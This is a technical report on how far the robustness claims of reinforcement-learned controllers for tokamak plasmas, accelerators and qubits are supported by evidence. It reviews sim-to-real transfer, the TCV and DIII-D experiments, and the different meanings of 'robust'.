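# Assurance evidence for reinforcement-learned controllers on tokamaks, accelerators and quantum devices

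## What is a learned controller, and what can it mean to call one robust?

A learned controller is a neural network that receives measurements from a machine and sends commands to its actuators, often thousands of times a second. Engineers define a numerical score for good behaviour instead of writing the control rule by hand, and a training program adjusts the network by trial and error until the score stops improving. This training method is called reinforcement learning, and the trained network is called a policy.

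Since 2022, physicists have run reinforcement-learned controllers on tokamaks (ring-shaped vessels that hold a hot ionised gas, or plasma, in magnetic fields for fusion research), on particle accelerators and on the qubits of quantum computers. Their papers often describe these controllers as robust, which can mean anything from having worked on one occasion to being unable to fail. Checking such a claim requires a clear idea of what is being claimed, as well as assurance evidence, meaning tests, measurements and analyses that give reasons to expect acceptable behaviour.

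### Holding a plasma at mid-height

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target, acts on the difference and measures again. Tokamaks need one because of how the plasma is shaped. Physicists stretch it vertically because an elongated plasma carries more current and keeps its heat better, but the magnetic field that stretches the plasma also pushes a displaced plasma further in the same direction. In this vertical instability, a small uncorrected displacement z₀ grows as z₀·e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, stabilised a plasma with γ above 1,400 per second on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement of 1 mm grows to 5 cm in under 3 milliseconds.

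If the controller loses this race, the plasma drifts into the wall and puts large heat loads and electromagnetic forces on the vessel's inner structures, as described in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026). This can lead to a disruption, the sudden loss of the plasma. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 disruptions in 251 consecutive shots on that machine, which is in China. A shot, or discharge, is one pulse of plasma from creation to end. Loss of vertical control caused 77% of the disruptions.

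EXL-50U also offers the simplest example of the loop. Every 0.1 milliseconds the control system compares the measured height of the plasma with the target and sets the voltage on a dedicated coil. The usual rule for choosing the voltage is a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the height error and u the voltage command. The proportional term grows with the error, the integral term builds up while an offset persists, and the derivative term slows a plasma that is moving fast. Engineers choose the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. On EXL-50U this rule typically holds plasmas that rest against a solid limiter to within millimetres, while plasmas in the divertor shape, whose outer field lines lead to an exhaust region, commonly keep oscillating by about 5 cm.

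A tokamak controller must regulate several quantities besides the plasma's height. A conventional scheme adds precomputed coil currents, further PID loops for radial position and plasma current, and an outer loop for shape. The shape loop needs equilibrium reconstruction, which infers the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements. Degrave and colleagues replaced all of this with one network.

### How training produces a policy

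Xing and colleagues' training set-up is small enough to describe completely. A simulator solves circuit equations for the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and computes how the height responds to each voltage. The network receives the height Z and returns a voltage between −180 and +180 volts. After every step the training program pays a reward

r = |Z before the step| − |Z after the step|

which is positive when the plasma has moved towards mid-height. An episode is one simulated attempt. It runs for at most 500 steps, or 50 milliseconds of plasma time, and a termination condition cuts it short if the plasma strays 5 cm. Between episodes the training algorithm shifts the network's weights towards actions that led to higher totals, and it keeps some randomness in the actions so that new ones get tried. After 100,000 steps, about ten seconds of simulated plasma, the team froze the network.

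If one ignores discounting (counting later rewards for slightly less), the reward terms cancel in pairs and the episode total is the starting distance minus the final distance. The total does not account for coil effort, or for the path the plasma took provided it never reached the 5 cm limit. Training makes a policy good at what the reward measures, in the situations the episodes contain. Any other desirable property is a by-product that someone has to test for.

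Degrave and colleagues used a richer score that combines errors in shape, current and position into one number between 0 and 1 at each step. Their termination conditions also represent operating limits such as maximum coil current, and a policy that triggers one of these conditions receives a large negative reward.

### Three kinds of apparatus

On a tokamak the measurements are mostly magnetic. The TCV policy reads 34 wire loops, 38 field probes and the currents in 19 coils, and sets the voltage on each coil 10,000 times a second. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports that DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, normally uses a shape loop at 4 kHz and a separate height loop at 20 kHz. A failure means a disruption, which a small research machine may survive many times and a power plant may not.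 Degrave and colleagues state that their policies carry no guarantee against disruptions, and recommend a fallback controller or an interlock on any machine that cannot tolerate them.

An accelerator policy typically reads beam position monitors or screens and changes magnet currents or the phases of the radio-frequency cavities that drive the beam. How fast it must act depends on the job (Anzalone, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*). In tuning, the policy takes a few tens of steps, perhaps seconds apart, and the settings then stay fixed. In feedback, it continuously corrects for disturbances. The orbit feedback of the Large Hadron Collider runs at tens of hertz, whereas at the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe the beam passes the monitor 2.7 million times a second and a policy needed 2.8 microseconds per decision. A lost beam can end a magnet's superconducting state, damage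 vacuum components, or make the surrounding material radioactive.

Quantum devices give a controller the least time to act. In Reuer, Landgraf and colleagues (2022), *Realizing a deep reinforcement learning agent discovering real-time feedback control strategies*, a policy resets a superconducting qubit to its lowest energy state. It receives the microwave signal from each measurement and chooses whether to flip the qubit, wait for another measurement, or stop. A flip follows after 451 nanoseconds, and this speed is necessary because such qubits hold their state for only microseconds. After training, about 0.2% of attempts leave the qubit in the wrong state, and the run usually just has to be repeated. Because failures do little harm, the policy can also learn on the device itself. Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025), in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*,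 adjusted more than a thousand control parameters of a quantum processor while it ran error correction. The experiment trains a bell-shaped probability distribution over parameter values, with no neural network. A bad trial does little harm there because each run prepares the quantum state afresh, but it would degrade the result of a single long computation.

### From the simulator to the machine

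Most tokamak policies and many accelerator policies are trained in simulation, because a network that fails thousands of times while learning could wreck the apparatus. Running such a policy on the apparatus without further training is called zero-shot transfer. Some authors also use "zero-shot" for a policy that follows target sequences absent from its training, but this report uses the term only for the step from simulator to apparatus. Any difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the apparatus is called the sim-to-real gap.

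*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates two things that the term "reality gap" tends to blur. One is the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment, which no simulator removes. The other is the difference in results for a given policy, |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the policy's average total reward. The results can agree even though the environments differ, if the policy is insensitive to the differences. They can also diverge badly, because a policy may earn its high simulated score by exploiting an error in the simulator. A close match over a dozen runs therefore does not show that the simulator is accurate, since those runs may have missed the conditions where it is wrong.

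The mismatch between simulator and machine can be large. When Xing and colleagues replayed one EXL-50U shot in their simulator using the operational PID rule, the simulated plasma tended towards large excursions or loss of control, although the real one had only oscillated. The simulation matched the shot after the team multiplied the simulated height signal by 2.3 and added realistic noise. The machine can also drift after the simulator is built. Anzalone lists temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling among the causes of such drift in accelerators.

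The standard remedy is parameter randomisation, also known as domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the training program draws the simulator's uncertain quantities at random from a chosen range. For TCV, Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the peakedness of its current, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They withheld the drawn values from the network, so it had to find behaviour that works across the range. Subbotin and colleagues write that this variation defines a "domain of robust applicability", outside which they expect control to become less precise.

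Randomisation can still favour a policy that fails in rare conditions. Reinforcement learning maximises an average, as Bukov and Marquardt (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology*. Suppose policy A scores 95 out of 100 in 99% of the simulated conditions and 0 in the remaining 1%, while policy B scores 93 everywhere. The averages are 94.05 and 93, so training prefers A. Subtracting 100 points for each failure lowers A's average only to 93.05, which is still above B's. A heavier penalty would reverse the order, but the designer has to choose it and has to include the difficult conditions in the simulated range. Widening that range can also weaken the theoretical guarantee on transfer to the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the sim-to-real gap under uniform randomisation that grows as N³ log N, where N is the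 number of candidate simulators.

### Five claims behind one word

The table separates the claims that "robust" can stand for. The example sentences are invented.

| Claim | Invented example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "The policy held the plasma at mid-height for 1.2 seconds in shot 4417." | An error in the record of that shot |
| Tolerance claim | "The policy keeps the height within 2 cm when the coil voltage arrives 0.2 ms late." | A larger error at that delay, other conditions being normal |
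| Reliability claim | "In heated plasmas at 150 kA, the policy loses control in at most 1 shot in 100." | More failures than that rate can plausibly produce |
| Worst-case claim | "The policy recovers from every starting height within 3 cm, at every growth rate up to 500 per second." | One failure anywhere in the set |
| Extrapolation claim | "The policy will also hold next year's higher-current plasmas, and those of a sister machine." | A failure there, which no present run can reveal |

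A worst-case claim is the strongest claim about a given set of conditions because, if it holds, the failure rate within the set is zero and the policy tolerates every disturbance the set includes. A low failure rate does not show which conditions the policy tolerates. A policy that loses 1 shot in 1,000 may do so at random, or it may fail every time at one combination of pressure and current that comes up once in 1,000 shots. The rate is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to an operator who plans to work at that combination.

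A reliability claim also needs to state its conditions, because a failure rate depends on the cases tested. Kumar and colleagues simulated a controller for a planned power plant in 24 cases and lost the plasma in four, or 17%. Their controller uses a neural network to estimate the growth rate, but an optimisation program picks the voltages. The team chose the cases to cover different plasmas, weakened actuators and sudden disturbances, so the 17% applies to those cases and does not predict how often a plant would lose its plasma. It is more useful to know that the losses occurred at the highest growth rates and at the limits of the actuators.

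Papers can easily mix up these claims, sometimes within a phrase. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) describes a policy for DIII-D that was trained with each of 114 magnetic sensors switched off with a probability of 30% per episode. Tests with randomly chosen sensors missing, and with the sensors that had actually broken on DIII-D, give good support for the claim that the policy tolerates missing sensors. But the paper calls the policy robust to "arbitrary sensor subsets", which, read literally, is a worst-case claim over 2¹¹⁴ combinations, including the one with no working sensors. Random sampling gives little evidence about the few combinations that might matter most, such as the loss of every probe on one side of the vessel.

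In conventional control engineering, a standard tool for claims about whole sets of conditions is the stability margin, which is how much error in gain, phase or delay a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. Learned controllers seldom come with one, and Anzalone finds no formal safety guarantee in any accelerator deployment so far. Claims about extrapolation have the weakest support, because the evidence for them always comes from conditions other than those they cover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, asks developers to report robustness to changes they did not calibrate for, because success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested ones.

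### Where evidence can come from

Simulation is the easiest source of evidence to obtain. Xing and colleagues tested their trained policy on simulated plasmas from three shots not used in its training, and could have tested it on thousands more with very little extra effort. Only simulation can cover a large set of conditions, including dangerous ones, so reliability and worst-case claims depend heavily on it and are subject to every error in the simulator.

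In a deliberate perturbation test, experimenters disturb the real apparatus and observe the response. During one DIII-D shot, operators switched off the fast height loop that had been assisting the policy. Google's team injected artificial drift into selected control parameters on its quantum processor. Such tests address tolerance claims most directly because the experimenters know the size and timing of the disturbance.

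Monitored live runs expose a policy to the noise, faults and drift the machine produces that day, including effects nobody thought to simulate. But these runs are few, short and selective. On EXL-50U the policy had control in just over ten shots, each time only within a preset window, after the conventional system had created the plasma and brought it to a steady state. A run that starts with a well-behaved handover from the conventional controller to the learned one doesn't show how the policy would cope with a bad handover.

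Most published numbers come from analysis after the run. Nobody observes a plasma's outline directly, so Degrave and colleagues computed it by equilibrium reconstruction and compared it with the target. Their reconstruction typically agrees with the outline visible on camera to about 1 cm. But like the policy, it starts from magnetic measurements, so a faulty probe could cause errors in both the control and the evaluation.

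## What was tested before learned controllers ran on the TCV tokamak, and what did the runs show?

TCV, the research tokamak in Lausanne, is well suited to testing unfamiliar controllers. Its 19 separately powered coils can produce an unusually wide range of plasma shapes, and because it is a small research machine, it can withstand the occasional loss of a plasma. It also runs often. Theiler, Adamek and colleagues count 3,517 successful shots in 2024 (*Progress and Innovations in the TCV Tokamak Research Programme*).

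Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which operates TCV, carried out two studies on the tokamak in which a single learned policy commanded the coils. Degrave, Felici and colleagues published the first in 2022. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023, journal version 2024), Tracey, Michi and colleagues tried to make the policies more accurate and quicker to train. Later work on learned magnetic control usually builds on these two studies.

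### The simulator and what it leaves out

Degrave and colleagues trained and checked their policies in FGE, a simulator from the Swiss Plasma Center. FGE solves circuit equations together with the Grad–Shafranov equation. The circuit equations give the currents in the coils and the metal vessel, which respond to the applied voltages and induce currents in one another and in the plasma. The Grad–Shafranov equation gives the plasma's shape and position by finding the arrangement in which the magnetic force on the plasma's current balances the outward push of its pressure. FGE takes 50,000 steps per simulated second, five for each command from the policy.

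FGE does not calculate how heat and electric current spread through the plasma, so the user has to supply the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and the peakedness of its current (how strongly the current concentrates near the centre). FGE also treats the total plasma current as one lumped quantity. Felici's workshop slides, *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), add that the simulator leaves out magnetic iron parts and currents in the thin layer outside the plasma's closed boundary. Its equations assume that the plasma is identical all the way round the ring, so FGE cannot simulate instabilities that break this symmetry. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Grad–Shafranov equation can have more than one solution for the same inputs, although practitioners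 normally assume that it has just one.

Degrave and colleagues accepted these simplifications because training takes a huge number of simulated steps, and a fuller model would have been too slow. Even so, FGE was slow. Tracey and colleagues report that one step of the control loop took about 2 seconds on a processor core during training, so simulating one second of plasma took around five hours. Degrave's team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually needed one to three days to train each policy.

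### What the training episodes varied

The 2022 training program randomised the three quantities that the user has to supply. It drew each value independently and held it constant for the whole episode, which lasted at most one second of plasma. The draws were log-uniform, so a value between 1 and 2 units was as likely as one between 2 and 4. Felici says the team had to add this randomisation to get a policy that would cope with the real machine.

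Because the three parameters are drawn independently, few episodes combine extreme values of all of them. All three land in the top tenth of their ranges, measured on the logarithmic scale, in about one episode in a thousand, too rarely to affect the average reward much.

The team also modelled the equipment between the policy and the plasma. TCV filters its raw sensor signals, which delays them, so the team added a fixed delay to the simulated measurements, along with random noise. They estimated both from a period when a real plasma was steady. The simulated power supplies had a fixed delay and a fixed bias taken from data, plus a voltage offset that changed from episode to episode. Degrave and colleagues call this model a conservative approximation of the real supplies.

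The description of the training mentions no dead sensor or change of delay, and the three plasma parameters stayed fixed during each episode. Each episode started from a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier TCV shot at the planned moment of handover. So the policy trained on steady plasmas with uncertain properties, measured by noisy but working instruments.

### Limits, weak spots and a speed test

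The team used rewards and termination conditions to keep the policy away from regions where they knew the FGE simulator represents the plasma or the equipment poorly. For example, a TCV power supply can stick and deliver no current for some time if the controller commands too little voltage when a coil current has to change direction. This behaviour was hard to model, so the team left it out of the simulator and gave lower rewards for coil currents near zero. The resulting policy commanded a high voltage whenever a current had to cross zero, and on TCV the current crossed without the supply sticking.

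Besides the limit on coil current, the termination conditions included a minimum for the edge safety factor, a measure of how the field lines twist at the plasma's edge. Felici's examples also include ending an episode if the plasma strayed too far from its target or if the equation solver failed to find an answer. Solver failure is a limit of the simulator, so a policy trained this way learns to stay where the simulator works, although a real plasma can go elsewhere. The termination conditions apply only in training. On TCV, the network has a learned tendency to avoid excessive coil current but contains no rule that forbids it.

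That tendency extends only to what the rewards cover. One policy had no reward for keeping the currents in TCV's two main transformer coils similar, and it used other coils to do part of their work, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The team added a reward to discourage this in later shots. In another case, the policy had targets only for position and current, and it made the plasma almost round. This was a good solution to the problem as posed, since a round plasma has no vertical instability, but the team had not asked for that shape.

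The only test with a clear pass mark was for speed. TCV's control loop repeats every 100 microseconds, and other processing takes up half of that, so the network has 50 microseconds to compute its 19 voltages. The team kept the network small enough to fit in the processor's fast memory, compiled it to machine code and used an automated benchmark to check that every compiled policy always met the deadline. They also switched off the randomness that policies use to explore during training, so that on TCV the same measurements always produce the same commands.

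There was no equivalent for the policy's behaviour. Degrave and colleagues monitored the simulated score of the non-random policy during training, but they describe no separate test cases and no minimum score required before a policy ran on the machine.

### The 2022 shots

The basic demonstration took a plasma through the stages of a typical shot. The policy took over 0.0872 seconds into the shot, raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kA, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 cm and switched it to the divertor shape. It then reversed these steps and lowered the current to 70 kA. Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for a current within 5 kA and a boundary within 2 cm of their targets. They trained a separate policy for each of the other experiments, using the same method with small changes to the reward.

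| Experiment on TCV | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| D-shape reversed (negative triangularity) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 |

ITER is the large international tokamak under construction in France. A snowflake plasma has two X-points close together. An X-point is a place where the boundary crosses itself and sends exhaust towards the wall. All the errors are root-mean-square values. The boundary error combines 32 points over thousands of moments, so individual points could miss by more than 2 cm even when the root-mean-square error is 1.6 cm. The boundary position comes from equilibrium reconstruction.

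The plasma with an elongation of 1.9, almost twice as tall as it was wide, is the hardest case for vertical control. At its growth rate of more than 1,400 per second, an uncorrected displacement grows by about 15% between one command and the next. The policy held this plasma on the real machine, but the growth rate is a calculated figure that depends on FGE, the simulator used to train the policy. The team obtained it by linearising FGE's equations around the reconstructed plasma.

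The heated shot is more informative about robustness, because the normalised pressure rose to 1.12, whereas it had stayed constant in every training episode. Beams of fast neutral atoms heated the plasma and took it into H-mode, a state in which it holds its energy better and its edge releases repeated bursts. The errors remained within the team's aims. One probable reason is that the policy has no memory and responds only to the latest measurements and targets, so a gradual rise in pressure resembles a series of plasmas that each have a fixed pressure. Degrave and colleagues conclude that the controller can "robustly adapt to a changing plasma state". Testing a known disturbance on the real machine gives a good kind of evidence for a tolerance claim, but this evidence comes from one shot with one heating programme.

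They ran the same policy once beforehand without heating, and the two shots matched closely until the heating began, about 0.56 seconds after handover. This is the only repeat they describe. It is some evidence that the machine and the policy behave consistently from shot to shot, but it cannot show how often the policy would fail or whether the heated part of the shot would repeat.

The droplet experiment went furthest from normal operation. The policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel, one above the other, and increased the current in both for the planned 200 milliseconds. The simulation for this experiment was cruder than for the other shots because it gave the droplets no pressure and used an older model of the plasma current. It also varied the starting currents of the transformer coils and the conductivity of each droplet.

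Despite these successes, Degrave and colleagues give no guarantee against disruptions. Training penalised the simulated conditions that correspond to disruptions, but they list an analysis of the nonlinear dynamics, which could quantify robustness, as future work. They extrapolate from the results to claim that this type of simulator can justifiably be used to test control of future tokamaks, but say they cannot predict performance on devices of a different kind.

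The published shots also came after development on the same machine. Brendan Tracey, speaking for Degrave and colleagues in November 2023, showed an early shot with 0.024 seconds of plasma next to a later one with 0.55 seconds. According to the slides, deployment "mostly just worked", but stability took several rounds of reward design, and the team had to upgrade the simulator before it got a successful policy. Early shots thus served partly as tests, and nobody has published a count of them.

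### A policy that improved only in simulation

Some quantities settled slightly away from their targets and stayed there, because the network had no memory and could not accumulate error over time as a PID controller does. A network with memory might have removed the offset, but both teams worried that it would adapt too closely to the simulator. Tracey and colleagues computed the average error in the plasma current so far and gave it to the network as an extra input. In simulation this greatly reduced the offset in the plasma current but slightly increased the shape errors. They give no figures for this change from runs on the tokamak.

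Their main route to better accuracy was the reward. For each quantity the designer picks two error levels, called "good" and "bad", and the reward for an error x is

r = 2 / (1 + 19^s), where s = (x − good) / (bad − good)

capped at 1. An error at the "good" level or below earns 1, and an error at the "bad" level earns 0.1. The 2022 settings for the plasma boundary were 5 mm and 5 cm, so a policy gained nothing by bringing a boundary point closer than 5 mm. Tracey and colleagues changed the levels to 0 and 2.5 cm. Under the new settings, reducing an error from 3.5 to 1.8 mm raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.89.

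The researchers tried the old and new settings on a simple task, holding a slightly elongated plasma still for one second. Over five training runs each, the simulated boundary error averaged 0.567 cm with the old settings and 0.201 cm with the new, with 95% intervals of ±0.221 cm and ±0.057 cm. Runs with the same settings differed only in their random numbers but still produced noticeably different policies, so evidence about one trained network does not automatically carry over to another trained the same way.

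The researchers then ran the task on TCV, with one shot for each of three policies: an older one, an updated one that used the old reward with a newer training program, and one with the shaped reward. The table also includes the snowflake experiment described below.

| Policy | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, older policy | 0.688 | 1.209 | 1.8 |
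| Boundary, updated policy | 0.350 | 0.698 | 2.0 |
| Boundary, shaped reward | 0.178 | 0.863 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake X-points, 2022 policy | 3.46 | 3.66 | 1.1 |
| Snowflake X-points, shaped reward | 0.27 | 1.74 | 6.4 |

In simulation, the shaped reward had halved the boundary error. On the tokamak, the policy trained with it did worse than the updated policy, although both beat the older one. The shaped policy's error was small just after handover and grew during the shot. Tracey and colleagues suspect the cause was the plasma's resistance, which in that shot was near the edge of the range used in training. The shaped policy may have been less tolerant of such values, and the effect of a higher resistance on the coil currents builds up over time.

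The explanation is plausible, and it would be easy to check by running both policies in the simulator at the resistance seen in the shot and looking for the same reversal. Tracey and colleagues report no such check. They also don't say how much the error varies when the same policy runs twice on this task. The two policies' errors on TCV differ by under 2 mm, and each policy ran for only one shot, so the difference could be due to the conditions that day.

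The lack of improvement is harder to attribute to chance. If the shaped policy's error had grown on the machine by the same factor as the updated policy's, it would have been about 0.36 cm, but the measured error was more than twice that. Tracey and colleagues conclude that reducing the simulated error further would gain little for this task, and that effort should now go into closing the sim-to-real gap.

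### The snowflake shot that disrupted

For the snowflake, training in simulation with a demanding reward from the start failed because the policy seldom brought in the second X-point and so received almost no reward to learn from. Tracey and colleagues therefore trained with the looser reward first and tightened it afterwards. Across five simulated runs, this reduced the X-point error by 57%, while extra training with the looser reward reduced it much less.

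The policy ran on TCV in shot 77505. It took over at 0.45 seconds, formed a snowflake with its X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to the target distance of 6.7 cm. The average X-point error was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in the comparable 2022 shot. Tracey and colleagues call this a 59.7% reduction, but the reduction from 3.66 to 1.74 cm is 52%. The error for the whole boundary was about 8% higher than in the older shot.

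The plasma then disrupted, 0.578 seconds after handover. The policy had struggled to keep a consistent shape, the plasma's vertical oscillations were growing, and its boundary kept switching from one X-point to the other. When two X-points lie almost equally close to the plasma, a small movement changes which of them defines its edge. Tracey and colleagues describe these events but do not identify what the simulator had missed.

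The 1.74 cm average tracking error covers only the period in which the policy still had control. By that measure the new policy did better, but it also lost the plasma. Average tracking error measures how close a plasma was to its target while it lasted, so it can improve even as the plasma gets nearer to a loss of control. The training score should in principle have reflected this, since it includes a large penalty for terminations, but the penalty applies only when the simulated plasma gets into trouble, and in simulation this policy tracked the X-points to within 0.27 cm.

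To shorten training, the team also divided the basic sequence into three parts and trained on them in separate copies of the simulator, which cut the time to a near-perfect score from about 40 hours to 10. Because the coil currents reset at the start of each part, the policy might have learned to push the coils too hard, or to change their currents abruptly where the parts joined. The team saw no sign of this in simulation, and one live shot on TCV went as expected. One run is reasonable evidence here because the team had named the hazard in advance and it would probably show up in any shot.

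### What simulated tests could sort out

Tracey and colleagues also tested in simulation how well a trained policy handles targets that were not in its training. They kept the weights of a policy for the basic sequence fixed and changed the target to a different plasma current or a lower position.

| Change to the target | Reward (maximum 100) | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 0.5 kA, 0.67 cm |
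| Current 10 kA higher | 94.7 | 2.8 kA |
| Current 20 kA higher | 89.9 | 5.7 kA |
| Current 50 kA lower | 76.7 | 6.3 kA |
| Plasma 2 cm lower | 97.3 | 0.78 cm |
| Plasma 10 cm lower | 84.7 | 3.4 cm |
| Plasma 20 cm lower | 33.5 | 4.9 cm |

If the 2022 aims of 5 kA and 2 cm are used as pass thresholds, the policy passes with a current 10 kA higher but fails with one 20 kA higher, and it passes with a shift of 2 cm but fails with one of 10 cm. The reward partly obscures these failures, since a boundary that is 3.4 cm off still scores 84.7 out of 100. With a 20 cm shift, the policy could no longer form the divertor shape. Retraining from the old policy fixed the 10 cm shift for two of three random seeds, but for the 20 cm shift it was worse than training from scratch.

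This is useful evidence of tolerance because the sizes of the changes are known and the table shows roughly where performance breaks down. However, the changes were to the targets, which operators choose. The boundary shots raised doubts about plasma resistance, which operators do not choose, and neither study reports a similar series for resistance, pressure or current peakedness beyond the training ranges.

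Tracey and colleagues recommend such simulated runs as an inexpensive check before a live experiment, and their results support using them to identify bad policies. Simulation revealed the problems with the 20 cm shift and with the snowflake policies trained on the demanding reward from the start. It also correctly ranked the older boundary policy below the two newer ones, as the TCV runs confirmed. However, it ranked the two newer policies in the wrong order, if the single shot of each is reliable, and it did not predict the snowflake disruption.

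This is roughly what one should expect from a simulator with fixed errors. A policy that misses by several centimetres in simulation has faults larger than the simulator's, and they will probably appear on the machine too. Once the simulated error is down to 2 or 3 mm, most of the error on the machine comes from things the simulator gets wrong, and two policies with nearly equal scores may respond to those quite differently. Further training can make matters worse because it adapts the policy to details that exist only in the simulator. Tracey and colleagues similarly say that better simulated results may be necessary for better shots but are not always sufficient.

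Only policies that passed in simulation ran on TCV, so nobody knows whether any that failed would have worked there.

### Later work on TCV

Reinforcement learning has since become one of several control approaches on TCV. Theiler and colleagues list its further development among eleven advances in control over two years, alongside a new model-based shape controller and other methods of vertical stabilisation. In 2025 the TCV team followed the earlier droplets with a stabilised doublet, in which two lobes of plasma share a surrounding layer. *First Achievement of Stationary Doublet Plasmas in the TCV Tokamak* describes plasmas that lasted several times as long as the current takes to redistribute itself, and credits a solver of the same type as FGE that can handle several plasma regions at once. Heiss, in *Simulation and Control of Doublet Plasmas in TCV*, reports closed-loop tests of a doublet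 shape controller in FGE, so the simulator is still used to test controllers.

Wang and colleagues, a group of thirteen that includes five people who worked on the 2022 paper, write that reinforcement learning raises concerns about transfer from simulation to reality and about compatibility with machine protection. Their neural network receives the desired shape and real-time estimates of the plasma's internal state, and returns target currents for the shaping coils. Conventional controllers then drive the coils to those currents and also control the plasma's position and total current. In TCV shots, this gave more accurate shapes than the standard preparation, without real-time feedback on the shape. Because the network never commands a voltage, a mistake in its output reaches the plasma as a wrong current target, while a conventional loop still handles the vertical instability.

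## What happened on DIII-D when conditions left the training range?

The TCV studies tried unfamiliar targets in simulation but did little to vary the plasma on the real machine. DIII-D offers the widest set of live tests that do vary it. During its 2024–2025 campaign, Subbotin and colleagues ran four learned controllers through changes in heating power, injections of fuel pellets and the loss of a conventional control loop that had been helping. Each policy holds one fixed plasma shape. *Nuclear Fusion* published the work in January 2026 under a new title that includes the word "static". In May 2026 Sorokin and colleagues, most of them from the same team, followed with a policy that accepts changing shapes and missing sensors.

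Most of these researchers work for Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company that calls the runs "piggyback experiments" on its *Publications* page. The policy took over near the end of shots that belonged to other research programmes, which saved machine time. By then, the conventional system had already formed the plasma and settled it near the target shape.

### Two ways of training on pressure

NSFsim, the training simulator, solves the same kind of force-balance and circuit equations as TCV's FGE. It adds a transport model, which calculates how heat and particles spread from the centre of the plasma to its edge, so the pressure can change during an episode.

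Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of NSFsim as a Grad-Shafranov equilibrium solver at DIII-D*, replayed five shots with different plasma shapes. They compared the results with the recorded sensor signals, with EFIT (DIII-D's standard code for equilibrium reconstruction) and with GSevolve, an established DIII-D simulator. The shapes agreed well. But the team chose low-pressure shots, and warned that errors in the magnetic calculation grow with pressure because the transport model had not been fully validated. They also added a small artificial magnetic flux to stop the simulated plasma from drifting up or down. The validation therefore provides little evidence about high pressure or vertical drift, both of which the later live tests stressed.

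Subbotin and colleagues trained two pairs of controllers, named after the years 2024 and 2025.

| Controller | Reference plasma | Starting states | Shots they came from | Magnetic sensors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL24-1 | H-mode | 119 | 5 | 94 |
| RL24-2 | L-mode | 1,898 | 9 | 94 |
| RL25-1 | H-mode | 2,230 | 14 | 78 |
| RL25-2 | H-mode | 2,230 | 14 | 69 |

L-mode is the ordinary state of a tokamak plasma and holds energy less well than H-mode. Starting states from the same shot resemble each other, so the number of shots is probably a better measure of the variety a controller was exposed to than the number of starting states.

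For the RL24 pair, the training program drew new plasma properties at the start of every episode. Electron and ion temperatures ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 eV at the centre and from 10 to 300 eV at the edge. The effective ion charge, which rises with impurities, ranged from 1 to 4. The program also shifted the starting coil currents by up to 100 A and added random noise to every simulated reading, with a standard deviation of 0.01 millitesla for the field probes, 0.01 milliweber for the flux loops and 100 A for the coil currents. In *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper on the same tests, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues describe the plasma ranges as wider than DIII-D's usual operation.

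The RL24 simulations left out beam heating to save computing time. Only the plasma's own current heated it, so it cooled during each episode. Starting with a hot plasma imitated strong heating, but only briefly.

The RL25 training instead used measured temperature and density profiles. For each episode, it multiplied them by a newly drawn factor of up to 4 and then held them constant. These policies could therefore train on a high-pressure plasma for a full second, the maximum episode length.

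There is little evidence from before the first live run. The trained policies reached 70–80% of the maximum possible score in simulation, which corresponds to a steady error of 1–2 cm if all the errors are similar. Subbotin and colleagues describe no separate simulated test, at high pressure or otherwise, that a policy had to pass before running on the machine.

### Three seconds, two of them without the fast height loop

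The first live test lasted 0.5 seconds, with DIII-D's fast height loop still running alongside the policy. In the next shot, the policy had control for 3 seconds, three times the longest training episode. The longer run gave the coil currents more time to drift. Training discounted future rewards so steeply that it effectively optimized the policy only about 10 milliseconds ahead, and it did little to discourage a slow drift until the drift had already spoiled the shape. No such drift ended the 3-second run.

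One second after handover, the team switched off the height loop. For the remaining two seconds or so, the policy alone kept the plasma at mid-height, and the quality of control did not change, although the policy sent 4,000 commands per second instead of the loop's 20,000. This is good evidence for a tolerance claim because the team knew exactly what it had removed and when. The evidence would be better if it included the growth rate of the plasma's vertical instability, which is needed to compare this plasma with the TCV plasma whose instability grew at 1,400 per second, and to judge how much more unstable this plasma could have been before the policy lost control of it.

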